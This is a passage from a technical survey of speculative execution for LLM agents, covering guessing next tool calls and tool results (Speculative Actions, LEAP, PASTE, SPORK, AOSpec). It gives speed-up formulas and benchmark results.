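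$$k-\left(k+\frac{a}{a+b}\right)\frac{p_k}{1+p_k}, \qquad p_k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If every guess were wrong, the system would make k unnecessary calls per step. A correct guess reduces that number because one of the early calls turns out to be the real next call, and because the system starts no early calls during the following step.

The table shows the results for p = 0.5 and a draft five times as fast, and the cost Ye and colleagues derive for guessing several steps ahead.

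| Strategy | Time saved | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| One guess | 28% | 39% |
| Two guesses | 36% | 79% |
| Three guesses | 39% | 121% |
| One guess per step, several steps ahead | 40% | 150% |

A third guess saves only another 3% of the time but raises the extra cost from 79% to 121%. The last row is not strictly comparable with the others because its formula counts the cost of a wrong call only until the real answer shows it was wrong, while the one-step formula counts the cost of the whole call.

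In practice, extra guesses are likely to help less than the formula suggests, because it treats each guess as independent and equally likely to be right, while a draft model usually puts its best guess first. In chess, a single guess was right 31.3% of the time. Two guesses included the right move 41.3% of the time and three guesses 54.7%, compared with the 53% and 68% expected if all the guesses had been independent and equally accurate.

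The formula also counts only the time a call runs, with the same weight for the draft model and the real calls. It leaves out the tokens read in the prompt, which made up nearly all the wasted tokens in Guan and colleagues' planning experiments.

### Launching only the promising guesses

An operator can save money by starting a call only if the guess behind it looks likely to be right. Suppose a predictor estimates the chance that each guess is right, and the system sorts the guesses from most to least likely, with chances p₁, p₂ and so on. If it has already launched m of them, another one helps only if all of those are wrong. Ye and colleagues prove that the system should launch the next guess as long as

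$$V\,(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_m)\,p_{m+1} \;\ge\; c$$

where c is the cost of an early call and V is the value of a correct guess. V is somewhat lower than the value of the time saved, because after a correct guess the system skips guessing in the next step and so gives up a chance to save more.

Suppose a correct guess is worth 10 cents, an early call costs 1.5 cents, and the three guesses have chances of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The first is worth 6 cents on average, so the system launches it. The second is worth 10 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 1.2 cents, which is less than the call costs, so the system stops there. If an early call cost 1 cent, the system would launch the second guess but not the third, which is worth only 0.28 cents.

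The rule is too cautious when only one guess can be right, as with chess moves. The second guess then adds its full 0.3 to the chance of success and is worth 3 cents.

In chess, Ye and colleagues tested a simpler version that launched only guesses that a predictor rated above 50%. It saved about as much time as always launching three guesses. It also used fewer extra tokens than always launching one, two or three, because it often launched fewer calls.

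The time saved is more surprising, because always launching three guesses should find the right move more often. Only one move can be right, so accurate estimates would put at most one guess above 50%. The predictor may have rated several moves too highly, or variation in the service's speed may have affected the comparison. Ye and colleagues plot the extra tokens for all these chess runs on a scale from 80% to 180%, so even the strategy that used the fewest tokens used nearly twice as many as playing without guesses.

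## LEAP: training a small model to predict the agent's decisions

A draft agent has to be fast and choose what the target would choose. Models that haven't been trained for this rarely do both. *Speculate While You Reason* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, as the target. A 0.6-billion-parameter model from the same family predicted the target's next tool call exactly 16.8% of the time on airline customer service tasks and 4.3% of the time on questions that require several searches. When prompted to skip its reasoning and name its own next call, the target was right more often, at 37.2% and 25.3%, but it is larger and slower.

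LEAP, the system that Xu and colleagues built, keeps the draft small and trains it to imitate one particular target.

### Training on the target's own actions

Xu and colleagues first ran the target alone on a set of training tasks and recorded each action it chose along with the history up to that point. This gave between 932 and 1,254 history-action pairs per benchmark. They then trained Qwen3-0.6B to write the action when given the history. Training changed only an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and took minutes on one GPU. The pairs leave out the target's reasoning, so the draft learns to write the action without reasoning first.

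The LEAP experiments use four benchmarks. In OpenAGI and TaskBench, the agent plans without running any tools. In TaskBench it also fills in arguments, such as the country in a passport application. In the telecom part of tau2-bench, the agent works through a customer's ticket with 44 tools. BFCL, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, consists of conversations in which a user makes several successive requests.

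The table gives the share of decisions by Qwen3-32B, on tasks outside the training set, that each model predicted exactly:

| Benchmark | 0.6B, untrained | 0.6B, trained | Qwen3-32B without reasoning | Qwen3-32B with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAGI | 12.8% | 75.0% | 76.6% | 97.3% |
| TaskBench | 25.0% | 75.2% | 84.8% | 96.9% |
| tau2-bench | 8.0% | 63.7% | 42.5% | 65.0% |
| BFCL | 2.0% | 66.7% | 62.6% | 91.9% |

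Training raised the draft model's agreement with the target from 2–25% to 64–75%. On the two benchmarks with working tools, the trained draft predicted the target's decisions better than the target model did without reasoning. Telecom decisions depend on a long policy document, and a model often decides differently when it skips the reasoning. Most draft agents in the planning systems were the target's own model run without reasoning.

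The draft has to agree with the target, whether or not the target is right. Xu and colleagues trained another draft on BFCL's official correct answers, and its agreement with the target was only 50.5%. In 63 test decisions where the target called a tool, this draft ended its turn 26 times, while the draft trained on the target's actions did so 3 times.

A draft also does worse on tasks unlike those it was trained on. On OpenAGI, it matched 82% of decisions in tasks whose sequence of actions also appeared in the training set, and 65% in the others. The draft trained on TaskBench matched 23% of decisions on OpenAGI, and most other transfers between benchmarks did no better than the untrained model, so each kind of work needs its own draft. Training a draft takes little data, though: 270 pairs were enough for 71.5% agreement on OpenAGI.

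Ji and colleagues instead trained the agent itself, alternating between teaching it to solve tasks and teaching it to predict its own next call. Across five test sets, the average share of Qwen3-4B's guesses that matched rose from 29.1% with prompting alone to 61.2%, while its success on the tasks held steady. This method needs no second model and reuses the KV cache, but unlike LEAP, it changes the target model. Ji and colleagues did not measure how much time the guesses saved.

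### One round with two guesses

LEAP works in rounds, like token-level speculative decoding. Suppose k is 2 and a customer's mobile data has stopped working.

1. The draft reads the history and proposes looking up the customer's account. The system runs this call in a copy of the environment and adds the result to a provisional history. From there, the draft proposes checking the data used on the line, and the system runs that call too.
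2. There are now three histories: the real one, the one with the first proposal added, and the one with both. The system sends all three to the target at the same time. For each, the target writes its reasoning and chooses an action.
3. The system compares the target's choices with the proposals in order and stops at the first mismatch. It cancels the checks that it no longer needs.

If the three checks take 10, 14 and 12 seconds and the two proposals take 0.4 seconds together, the possible results are:

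| What matches | What the system commits | Time with LEAP | Time for the target alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both proposals | both proposals and the target's third choice | 14.4 s | 36 s |
| Only the first | the first proposal and the target's second choice | 14.4 s | 24 s |
| Neither | the target's first choice | 10.4 s | 10 s |

When both proposals match, the third choice is a bonus, like the extra token at the end of a fully accepted draft. The system does not run an accepted call again, because the copy of the environment in which it ran becomes the real one. If a proposal fails, the system discards the copy made for it. All the tools in these benchmarks are simulations that run on the same machine, so the environment is easy to copy.

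Unlike the planning systems, LEAP finishes drafting before the target starts, so drafting time adds to every round. In return, both models fit on a single Nvidia H100 chip.

### The speed-up formula

Xu and colleagues estimate the speed-up for tools that take almost no time as

$$S \approx \frac{c}{\beta + D}$$

c is the average number of actions committed per round. In the token formula, the same letter stood for drafting time. β is how long a round waits for the target, and D is how long the round spends drafting. Both are multiples of the average time the target takes for one step alone.

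β is usually above 1 because a round waits for the slowest of the checks it uses. In the example above, a round with two matches waits 14 seconds, although the average check takes 12.

On tau2-bench, c was 1.92, β was 1.15 and D was 0.03. The formula gives a speed-up of 1.92/1.18 = 1.63, and the measured speed-up was 1.61. The target takes 12.4 seconds per step, so a round, which commits nearly two steps, lasts about 14.6 seconds. An average task of 14 steps takes about 107 seconds instead of 172.

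The value of c follows from how often the proposals match:

$$c = 1 + q_1 + q_2 + \dots + q_k - e$$

where q₁ is the share of rounds in which the first proposal matches, q₂ the share in which the first two do, and so on. The 1 is the action that the target always supplies, and e is the share of rounds in which an accepted proposal ends the task and leaves no room for a bonus. In a separate tau2-bench run, q₁ was 0.64, q₂ was 0.35 and e was 0.11, which gives c = 1.88. If tasks never ended and each proposal passed independently with probability p, c would be 1 + p + … + pᵏ, exactly as for tokens.

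Proposing further ahead raises c, β and D together. With three proposals instead of two, the speed-up on tau2-bench rose from 1.58 to 1.79. Adding a proposal increases the speed-up roughly when the chance that it and all earlier ones match exceeds the current speed-up times the relative time a draft takes. On OpenAGI with three proposals, that threshold was 1.51 × 0.06 = 0.09. A fourth proposal would match in 14% of rounds, so it would help, but only slightly. Five proposals gave a speed-up of 1.57, and the difference is within the margin of error.

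Given the match rates and drafting times from each run, the formula came within 0.10 of the measured speed-up in 19 of 21 configurations. When Xu and colleagues estimated the match rates beforehand, it came that close in 12 of 18. In the other six, it overestimated the speed-up and underestimated the waiting time in the rounds.

### When a better draft is slower

Xu and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with a second target, Google's open model Gemma-4-31B, and with drafts of three sizes. Whole tasks sped up by these factors:

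| Benchmark | Qwen3-32B: 0.6B draft | 1.7B | 4B | Gemma-4-31B: 0.6B draft | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAGI | 1.50 | 1.55 | 1.46 | 1.55 | 1.55 | 1.52 |
| TaskBench | 1.38 | 1.47 | 1.36 | 1.60 | 1.68 | 1.62 |
| tau2-bench | 1.61 | 1.63 | 1.56 | 1.63 | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| BFCL | 1.18 | 1.28 | 1.34 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.16 |

The smallest draft model made tasks run 1.10 to 1.63 times as fast. The test sets had only 40 to 63 tasks, so differences of a few hundredths mean little on their own.

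The largest draft usually agreed with the target most often but was fastest only on BFCL. The OpenAGI runs with Qwen3-32B show why:

| Draft | Agreement | c | β | D | c/(β + D) | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 75.4% | 2.05 | 1.19 | 0.17 | 1.51 | 1.50 |
| 1.7B | 77.6% | 2.18 | 1.21 | 0.20 | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| 4B | 78.7% | 2.26 | 1.25 | 0.28 | 1.48 | 1.46 |

On OpenAGI, moving from the smallest draft model to the largest raised the number of actions per round by 10% but made each round 12% longer. The target model takes only 1.1 seconds per step there, so even a fast draft model takes a noticeable fraction of that time. On BFCL, where a step takes 10.8 seconds, the 4B draft model committed 16% more actions per round and made rounds only 3% longer, so it was faster overall.

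Using the target without reasoning as its own draft is an extreme case. On OpenAGI, 78% of its proposals passed, slightly more than the trained draft's 75%, but drafting took 0.61 of a target step per round, so the speed-up was only 1.16. With Gemma, whose steps take about twice as long there, the speed-up was 1.48. If the draft ran ahead while the target was still checking, drafting would add no delay. According to the formula, that would raise LEAP's own speed-up on OpenAGI from 1.47 to 1.72.

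LEAP uses less extra computing than the planning systems. It cancels checks after a mismatch, so on tau2-bench the target wrote only 1.16 times as many tokens as it did alone. Xu and colleagues recommend starting with the 0.6B draft model and one proposal per round.

### Short tasks leave little to guess

A round cannot commit more steps than the task has left. An OpenAGI task averages 4.2 steps, so the draft often reaches the end of the plan before it has made all three proposals. It made a third proposal in only 62% of rounds. Accepted proposals ended the task so often that e was 0.38, compared with 0.11 on tau2-bench, where tasks average 14 steps.

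On BFCL, the draft cannot speculate past the end of a turn because it cannot predict the user's next message, and turns average 2.6 steps. In about a quarter of rounds, the draft proposes nothing and the target only confirms that the turn is over. The target accepts a second proposal in just 7% of rounds. The 0.6B draft therefore committed an average of 1.44 actions per round.

Within a single benchmark, shorter tasks sometimes sped up more. OpenAGI tasks of three steps ran 1.54 times as fast with LEAP, and those of six or more steps ran 1.39 times as fast, because the draft model predicts short plans best. These groups contained only 15 and 9 tasks.

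### Training while the agent works

Collecting the training pairs in advance is optional. The system commits only actions the target chose, so it produces new training pairs as it runs.

Xu and colleagues started with the untrained 0.6B model and ran OpenAGI's 250 training tasks in batches of 25. After each batch, they used a second GPU to train a new adapter on all the actions so far, then loaded it into the draft server. Agreement reached 53% after the first 25 tasks, 67% after 75 and 74% after all 250, compared with 75% for the draft trained in advance. The first batch ran slightly slower than with the target alone, but from the fourth batch on the speed-up was 1.4 to 1.5. On tau2-bench, agreement rose from 8% to 66% within 60 tasks. With the final adapter, the test tasks ran 1.61 times as fast, the same speed-up as with the draft trained in advance.

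These speeds exclude training time, during which the servers waited. Each update took 27 to 73 seconds on OpenAGI and 3 to 18 minutes on tau2-bench, and took longer as the number of stored actions grew. On OpenAGI, continuing from the previous adapter and mixing in a sample of older pairs kept updates to about 22 seconds. Agreement dropped by six points along the way but ended at the same level. Online training also helps at the token level. In *When RL Meets Adaptive Speculative Training* (2026), a drafter that kept learning while it served requests had longer drafts accepted than one that stayed fixed.

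### The target's actions, but not always its trajectory

LEAP's guarantee covers single actions. The target itself generated every action the system commits, from exactly the history the system has when it commits the action. Xu and colleagues replayed 938 speculative runs to check this, and all of them passed.

The guarantee would extend to the whole task if the target always gave the same answer to the same history and the tools behaved the same way each time. Xu and colleagues ran the target at temperature 0 and counted how often two runs of a task made identical decisions from start to finish, ignoring the wording of replies:

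| Benchmark | Target alone, two runs | Target alone and LEAP | LEAP, two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAGI | 100% | 95.5% | 96.5% |
| TaskBench | 100% | 82.8% | 81.7% |
| tau2-bench | 100% | 1.3% | 45.0% |
| BFCL | 100% | 34.2% | 60.0% |

Almost no trajectories on tau2-bench stayed the same. Even a 27% chance of a different choice at each step leaves only about 1% of tasks unchanged after 14 decisions.

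The main cause is rounding, which can change when a chip processes several requests together, because it may then add the numbers in a different order. The target handles one request at a time when it runs alone, but LEAP sends it up to k + 1 at once. The AI company Thinking Machines demonstrated the effect in its post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. It asked the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and received 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

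A small difference in wording can lead an agent to take a different action. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) compared two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 on the same bug in Django, a web framework. The reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first searched a single file and later put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task. Neither run used speculation, so an operator whose server handles many requests together already has this kind of variation.

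To see how much of the divergence came from running checks together, Xu and colleagues made the server process them one at a time. On TaskBench, 57 of 60 trajectories then matched those of the target alone, up from 50. On tau2-bench, 8 of 20 did, up from none. They did not find what caused the remaining divergence. The KV cache may play a part, since Thinking Machines points out that results can also depend on how much of a text the server reads from the cache rather than processes afresh. The company's modified software, which always adds numbers in the same order, made all 1,000 Feynman texts identical, but in a separate speed test it took 42 seconds instead of 26.

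Different trajectories did not lead to noticeably worse results. In 16 comparisons on tau2-bench and BFCL, the agent solved more tasks with LEAP in eight, fewer in five and the same number in three, and the difference was never more than three tasks. With Qwen3-32B on tau2-bench, for example, the target solved 22 of 40 tasks alone, and 23, 24 and 21 with the three drafts. But three tasks out of 40 is 7.5 percentage points, so these tests could miss a small loss. Speculation also caused two failures in one tau2-bench run, in which the target used up its limit of 2,048 tokens without choosing an action. This did not happen when the target worked alone from the same history.

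### How close a draft can get

The recorded tau2-bench decisions were sampled at temperature 0.6, and even the target matched only 65% of them when rerun at temperature 0. The trained drafts matched 63.7%, 68.1% and 69.5%, in order of size.

The two larger drafts therefore predicted the target's recorded actions better than the target itself did. This is possible because the target at temperature 0 follows one line of reasoning, which may not lead to the action it chooses most often over many attempts. A draft trained on many recorded decisions can learn that most common action.

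A rejected proposal is therefore weak evidence that the draft made a mistake, because even a draft that always proposes the target's usual choice would sometimes fail the exact-match check. The size of the draft also made little difference in the live tau2-bench runs at temperature 0, where 65%, 63% and 66% of proposals passed. Accepting many more proposals with this target would require changing the check.

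Other target models are more consistent. With Gemma as the target, about 80% of proposals passed on tau2-bench. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), models answered 20 questions five times each at temperature 0.7. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.7 different action sequences per question, and Llama 3.1 70B averaged 3.3.

### Slow tools

The tools in these benchmarks answer within 0.07 seconds. Real ones can take much longer, and LEAP does nothing to hide that time. Xu and colleagues extend the formula to cover it:

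$$S \approx \frac{c\,(1 + f\tau)}{\beta + D + g\tau}$$

Here τ is the time of a tool call divided by the time of a target step, f is the share of ordinary steps that run a tool, and g is the number of tool calls per round that the target itself chooses. D now includes the time to run the drafted calls.

They tested this with an artificial delay on every tool call:

| Delay per call | Speed-up on tau2-bench | Speed-up on BFCL |
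|---|---|---|
| none | 1.58 | 1.20 |
| 2 seconds | 1.41 | 1.07 |
| 5 seconds | 1.20 | 1.02 |

With a 5-second delay on tau2-bench, τ is 0.40, and f and g are both 1. The target alone needs 12.4 + 5 = 17.4 seconds per step. A round with LEAP takes about 14.4 seconds for the checks, 9.2 for drafting and running the drafted calls, and 5 for the target's own call. The round therefore takes 28.6 seconds and completes 1.88 steps, which is 15.2 seconds per step and a speed-up of about 1.15.

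The drafted calls run one after another, and the system waits even for the wrong ones. A round therefore spends nearly 14 seconds on tools, while the target alone would spend about 9.4 seconds on the same steps. With a delay of 8.9 seconds, the average tool wait in the BrowseComp timings, the formula gives a speed-up of about 1.02.

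## AOSpec: starting tool calls early and predicting their results

LEAP shortens the time an agent spends reasoning but not the time it spends waiting for tools. A second group of systems reduces that wait by running the model and its tools at the same time.

### Three ways to overlap model and tool

Li and colleagues distinguish three forms of this, according to what the draft model guesses.

| What the draft model guesses | When it guesses | What starts early | Largest saving from a correct guess |
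|---|---|---|---|
| The next tool call | while the target model is reasoning | the tool call | the tool's running time |
| The result of the current call | while the tool is running | the target's next turn | the target's writing time |
| Both, one after the other | while the tool is running | the next turn and the next call | both times added together |

The actual saving is smaller because guessing takes time. Let M be the time the target takes to write one turn, T the time a tool takes to run, and d the time a guess takes. Correctly guessing the call saves the smaller of T and M − d. Correctly guessing the result saves the smaller of M and T − d.

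Suppose the model takes 10 seconds per turn, a tool runs for 6 seconds and a guess takes 1 second. In the ordinary loop, running one tool, writing the next call and running that call takes 22 seconds. Starting the second call early cuts this to 16 seconds, and guessing the first result instead cuts it to 17. Doing both takes 11 seconds if both guesses are right.

A wrong tool call has already run by the time the target model rejects it, so it can have effects outside the model, whereas a wrongly predicted result only wastes some of the target's tokens.

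### Why early calls less than double the speed

Nichols, Jekel and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Agentic Language Model Inference via Speculative Tool Calls*, calculated how much the first form can save. If a share a of the guesses is right, the speed-up is

$$S = \frac{M+T}{a\,\max(M,\,d+T) + (1-a)(M+T)}$$

When a guess is correct, the target's writing runs in parallel with the guess and the tool call that follows it, and the turn takes as long as the slower of these two jobs. The slower job takes at least half of their combined time, which is M + T plus the time for the guess. The turn takes more than half of M + T, so the speed-up stays below 2 even if every guess is right.

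With M = 10 seconds and d = 1 second, the formula gives:

| Tool time | Speed-up, every guess right | Speed-up, half the guesses right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 1.10 | 1.05 |
| 3 s | 1.30 | 1.13 |
| 9 s | 1.90 | 1.31 |
| 50 s | 1.18 | 1.08 |

The speedup is largest when the tool takes about as long as the model. A short tool call adds little waiting time that could be saved, and a long one keeps running after the model has finished. As with the one-step guesses in Speculative Actions, a system has to start calls several turns ahead to exceed the twofold limit on speedup.

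Nichols and colleagues tested this with GPT-OSS-120B, a large open model from OpenAI, and small draft models already trained to call tools. The best draft model correctly guessed about 80% of the calls in BFCL. BFCL describes its tools but doesn't provide working versions, so the team wrote the tools' answers in advance and set the delays by hand. Agents finished 6–21% sooner, with the largest saving at delays of 2–2.5 seconds, close to the time the target model spent writing.

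Another experiment paired two commercial models, with GPT-5 as the target and the much cheaper GPT-5-nano as the draft. One guess per turn saved nearly 10% of the time and raised the cost by 4%. Nine guesses per turn cost 25–30% extra and saved only slightly more time.

### Where the guesses come from

Guesses can also come from logs of earlier tasks instead of a draft model, as in *Act While Thinking* (Sui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Its system, PASTE, looks for sequences of tool calls that recur across tasks. For example, PASTE gives a probability of 0.9 that after a successful search, the agent will fetch the page listed first in the results. If that fetch fails, PASTE gives a probability of 0.8 that the agent will try the second result.

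A pattern records where an argument comes from instead of its value, so the same pattern works for any search query. PASTE fills in the page's address when the search returns and fetches the page while the model is still processing the results. It runs guessed calls only on spare capacity and stops them when a real call needs the machine.

At best, PASTE's first choice was the right tool 27.8% of the time, and its top three choices included the right tool 43.9% of the time. But it can run many guesses when machines are idle, and in the best case 93.8% of calls matched one of them. The paper's summary gives 48.5% as the average reduction in task time, but the detailed results give it as the maximum. On average, PASTE was 1.25 and 1.32 times as fast as two systems for scheduling cloud functions, taking 20% and 24% less time.

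SPORK, the system built by Bai and colleagues, uses the target model as its own draft model. Just after the target writes its first token, the server starts a second generation, called a probe, from the same prompt and forces it to write a tool call without reasoning first. The probe reuses the target's KV cache, so it takes 0.35 seconds instead of 1.6.

With Qwen3-32B, the probe named the right tool 74.6–99.6% of the time on five benchmarks. Its arguments were much less accurate. On GAIA, they were exactly right in 7.6% of cases at the start of the reasoning, 61.0% when 80% of the way through, and 97.5% at the end. A later probe is more accurate but leaves less time for the tool to run while the model is still writing. SPORK therefore sends new probes as the reasoning grows, and runs a call only when the model gives the tool's name a high enough probability. On GAIA, this raised the share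 of turns with a correct early call from 22% to 37%.

The 95th-percentile time for a GAIA question fell from 131.9 to 108.1 seconds, or 18%, and the median fell by 10%. On HotpotQA, where a search takes only 0.9 seconds, the 95th-percentile speed-up was just 1.06×. A model that calls tools without reasoning first gains nothing, because it writes no reasoning that the tool call could overlap with.

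On tau2-bench, a smaller draft model with 4 billion parameters guessed 59% of the calls exactly, compared with 79% for Qwen3-32B's own probe. The draft model finished sooner, but both models' guesses were usually ready in time.

Ji and colleagues, who trained the target to predict its own calls, got a similar gain with a second model, Qwen3.5-4B, whose average share of exact matches rose from 33.2% to 66.3%. Training has to cover the kind of work the agent will do. Training a Qwen3-4B agent on search questions improved its predictions of its own calls in airline customer service from 35.6% to 45.6%, but lowered its success rate on those tasks from 21.6% to 17.6%.

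### The read-only rule

Like Speculative Actions, all of these systems need calls that do no harm if the guess is wrong. They usually run only tools that read information, such as a web search or a database lookup. Li and colleagues make a fixed list of such tools for each benchmark, and SPORK uses a similar list. In PASTE, the operator writes a policy that can forbid every tool by default. One example policy allows web searches and limits software installation to a dry run, which reports what would happen without installing anything.

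PASTE does not itself determine whether a tool is harmless, so its safety depends on the policy being correct. In the tests, it blocked 602 possible side effects among more than 20,000 guessed actions. Nichols and colleagues also require that the tool use few resources, because the system may run it many times without using the results.

Even a correctly guessed read can return the wrong answer if it runs too early. If an agent is cancelling an order and the system guesses that the agent will look up the order next, the lookup may run before the cancellation finishes and return the old status. This can happen when a guessed call overlaps with an earlier call that changes something. Reads also pose a privacy risk, since a search sent to an outside service reveals the query even if the agent never uses the result.

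The rule excludes much of the slowest work. Yu and colleagues name builds, tests and service restarts as the slow part of a coding agent's loop, and all of these change files or running programs. Both AOSpec and TomasuLLM, Yu and colleagues' system, run such commands in copies of the agent's environment.

### A few slow calls hold nearly all the tool time

In *AOSPEC*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) combined starting tool calls early with predicting their results. They first examined 1,921 recorded runs on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents. The runs covered nine pairings of a model with a harness.

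Only 17% of the calls lasted a second or more, but those calls accounted for 97% of the tool time. Guessing only the long calls correctly would give a hit rate of 17% and could hide nearly all the waiting, while guessing only the short ones correctly would give a hit rate of 83% and could hide 3% of it. The hit rates that most papers report are therefore a poor measure of the time saved.

The second finding is that starting calls early saves less time when the target model is faster. A call that starts when the target begins its turn can overlap only with that turn. If the target writes 500 tokens before requesting a 60-second build, an early start saves 10 seconds at 20 milliseconds per token, but only half a second at 1 millisecond per token. Across the recordings, this change in speed reduced the maximum overlap from 43.3% to 25.7%.

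Starting calls five steps ahead would raise the maximum at the faster speed to 65.2%. But earlier systems that look this far ahead need every guess along the way to be right. Chen and colleagues found that the exact sequence of guessed calls matched as follows:

| Steps ahead | Whole sequence matched | Expected if every step matched 20.9% of the time, independently |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.9% | 20.9% |
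| 3 | 2.4% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 0.04% |

Long sequences match more often than they would if each guess were independent, probably because some stretches of work are routine, but these matches are still far too rare to be useful.

Some results also depend on information the model doesn't have. A draft model can often predict the output of a file comparison if both files are already in the history, but it cannot determine how accurate a newly trained model will be. That result is available early only if the command runs early.

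### Choosing which result to guess

While a tool is running, AOSpec's draft model proposes possible results and the target starts its next turn from several of them. Since the slow calls matter most, the system ranks each candidate result c by

$$V(c) = p(c)\,\hat T(c)$$

where p is the probability the draft model gives the result and T̂ is the time that similar results took to arrive in past runs. Chen and colleagues call this method expected value decoding.

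A tool call's running time can depend heavily on its result. Suppose the agent starts a build. The draft model gives a probability of 0.6 to a missing-file error, which usually appears after 1 second, and 0.3 to a success message, which usually takes 60 seconds. Multiplying probability by running time gives the error a value of 0.6 seconds and the success message a value of 18 seconds. If there is room for only one guess, the system should prepare for success. The error is more likely, but guessing it correctly would usually save at most about 1 second.

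Chen and colleagues tested this ranking on two of the nine pairings, with one guess per call. It hid 60.5 seconds of tool time per task, compared with 47.6 seconds for ranking by probability alone and 39.4 seconds for ranking by time alone, which favoured slow results that were unlikely to occur. Among calls longer than a minute, 21.0% were guessed correctly with this ranking, up from 18.4% with the probability ranking.

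AOSpec used Qwen3-0.6B as the draft model for predicting tool results. Training on recorded runs raised the accuracy of its first guess from 2.4% to 29.1%. With five guesses, the untrained model reached 28.1% and the trained one 32.9%, so extra guesses can largely replace training if the operator has the resources to run them.

The system keeps a provisional turn only if the guessed result matches the real one byte for byte. A different process number or timestamp is enough to fail the check. Chen and colleagues suggest ignoring such details, which would let the system accept more guesses but slightly change what the target reads.

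### Checking the call and its starting point

For results that only execution can provide, AOSpec runs guessed commands in sandbox forks. Each fork records the command and the version of the files from which it started. When the target writes its own command, the system accepts a fork if two conditions hold:

- the tool and all its arguments are the same
- the files in the official environment still have the version from which the fork started

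Each version has an identifying code that changes whenever a file changes, so the second check compares two codes instead of searching through all the files.

The system does not need to guess the steps in between. Suppose an agent reads two files and then runs a test suite that takes 60 seconds. The target needs 5 seconds to write each of the three commands, and each read takes 1 second. If the system guesses at the start that the agent will run the tests later, it can launch them in a fork immediately. Reading files doesn't change the version, so the fork is still valid when the target asks for the tests. By then they have been running for 5 + 1 + 5 + 1 + 5 = 17 seconds, and the agent waits another 43 seconds. Starting them only one step early would leave a wait of 55 seconds.

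If the agent edits a file before running the tests, the version changes and the system discards the fork. This limits the benefit for coding agents, which often test a change they have just made.

Guessing the right command is still difficult. With 32 guesses, one of them matched the next command 23.7% of the time and the command ten steps ahead 7.7% of the time. A whole sequence of five guesses was correct in only 1.2% of cases.

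One full step works like this:

1. When the target starts a turn, the system launches up to eight guessed commands in separate forks.
2. The target writes its command. If a fork passes both checks, the system uses it. Otherwise, it runs the command from the official environment.
3. If the command is still running, the draft model proposes up to five results, and the target starts a provisional next turn from each.
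4. When the real result arrives, the system keeps the turn that began from an identical result. If there is none, the target starts again from the real one.
5. The system commits the new files and discards every fork whose starting version is out of date.

Chen and colleagues call AOSpec lossless because every committed result comes from running the target's own command on the right files. Forks also let AOSpec run commands that write files, which the read-only rule forbids. The guarantee covers only the file system. Copying the files cannot undo a message sent over the network, so AOSpec does not start commands with such effects early.

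### Time saved on recorded runs

The tests covered five generation speeds, from 20 milliseconds per token down to 1. Averaged over the nine pairings, AOSpec saved 11.8% of the time at the slowest speed (a 1.13× speed-up) and 32.5% at the fastest (1.48×). The strongest of the other practical methods saved 4.3% and 12.2%.

At 10 milliseconds per token, predicting results alone saved 12.0% and starting commands early alone saved 7.1%. Together they saved 17.0%, slightly less than the sum because both sometimes save the same waiting time.

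The savings were largest on the longest tasks. At 10 milliseconds per token, the time per task was:

| | No speculation | Next command always guessed correctly | AOSpec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 229 s | 220 s | 204 s |
| 95th percentile | 1,842 s | 1,669 s | 1,285 s |
| 99th percentile | 7,780 s | 7,750 s | 4,449 s |

The middle column assumes perfect guesses one step ahead. Such guesses barely help the slowest tasks, where one command can run much longer than the target model takes to write a turn. AOSpec cut the 99th percentile by 42.8% because it can start commands further ahead and continue reasoning from a guessed result.

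The draft model that predicts tool results also worked on tasks unlike its training data. On SWE-bench, without further training, AOSpec saved 18.9% at the fastest speed, compared with 4.2% for the best alternative.

### What replayed runs can show

Chen and colleagues tested AOSpec by replaying recorded agent runs and calculating how long each would have taken. They did not run agents live because live agents may take different steps each time, which would make the systems hard to compare. Replay gives every system the same commands and results. It can measure how often guesses match and how much waiting they could avoid, including at generation speeds that the original models did not reach.

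Because the recorded steps are fixed, the replay cannot test whether the agent would still solve its tasks. This matters because Speculative Actions also promised lossless results, but its released code solved fewer customer-service tasks when Wang and colleagues ran it live. The replay also calculates the target's time from the number of tokens it wrote, at a fixed speed per token. Provisional turns therefore never slow down the real one in the replay, although each is an extra request to the target.

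In some settings, this makes little difference. Li and colleagues ran their system live on ALFWorld with environment delays from 2 to 20 seconds, and the savings closely followed the predictions from replay. In that test, each guess was a separate request to a large commercial service.

Extra requests matter more when they share the same chips. Montgomery, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *OBSSPEC*, guessed tool results during reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts thousands of tasks and learns from its successes. They measured agents running commands in real sandboxes, with many agents sharing the target's chips. A 0.6-billion-parameter draft model predicted 66.4% of the results exactly, and needed 0.1 seconds for a guess while the average command took 1.7. Its accuracy varied by command:

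| Command | Purpose | Results predicted exactly |
|---|---|---|
| mkdir | create a folder | 96.7% |
| cat | print a file | 80.0% |
| python3 | run a program | 48.5% |
| date | print the time | 0.2% |

With one guess per command, the agents finished 9.3% sooner for an 8-billion-parameter target model and 14.2% sooner for a 32-billion-parameter one. Allowing up to eight guesses raised the share of commands with a correct guess by only 2.6 percentage points, because the draft model often repeated its guesses. The extra guesses also competed for the same chips, so the target generated text 26% more slowly and the agents took 25% longer than with one guess. AOSpec's five guesses per command could cause a similar slowdown on a busy server. On a commercial service, the operator would mainly notice the extra cost.

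For guessing results to save time, the agent must also spend enough time waiting for tools. Montgomery and colleagues tried the same method on mathematics problems, where the agent made an average of 3.4 tool calls per task and spent 21% of its time waiting for them, compared with 11.7 calls and 47% in the earlier tasks. The average mathematics task took 56.4 seconds with guessing and 55.8 without.

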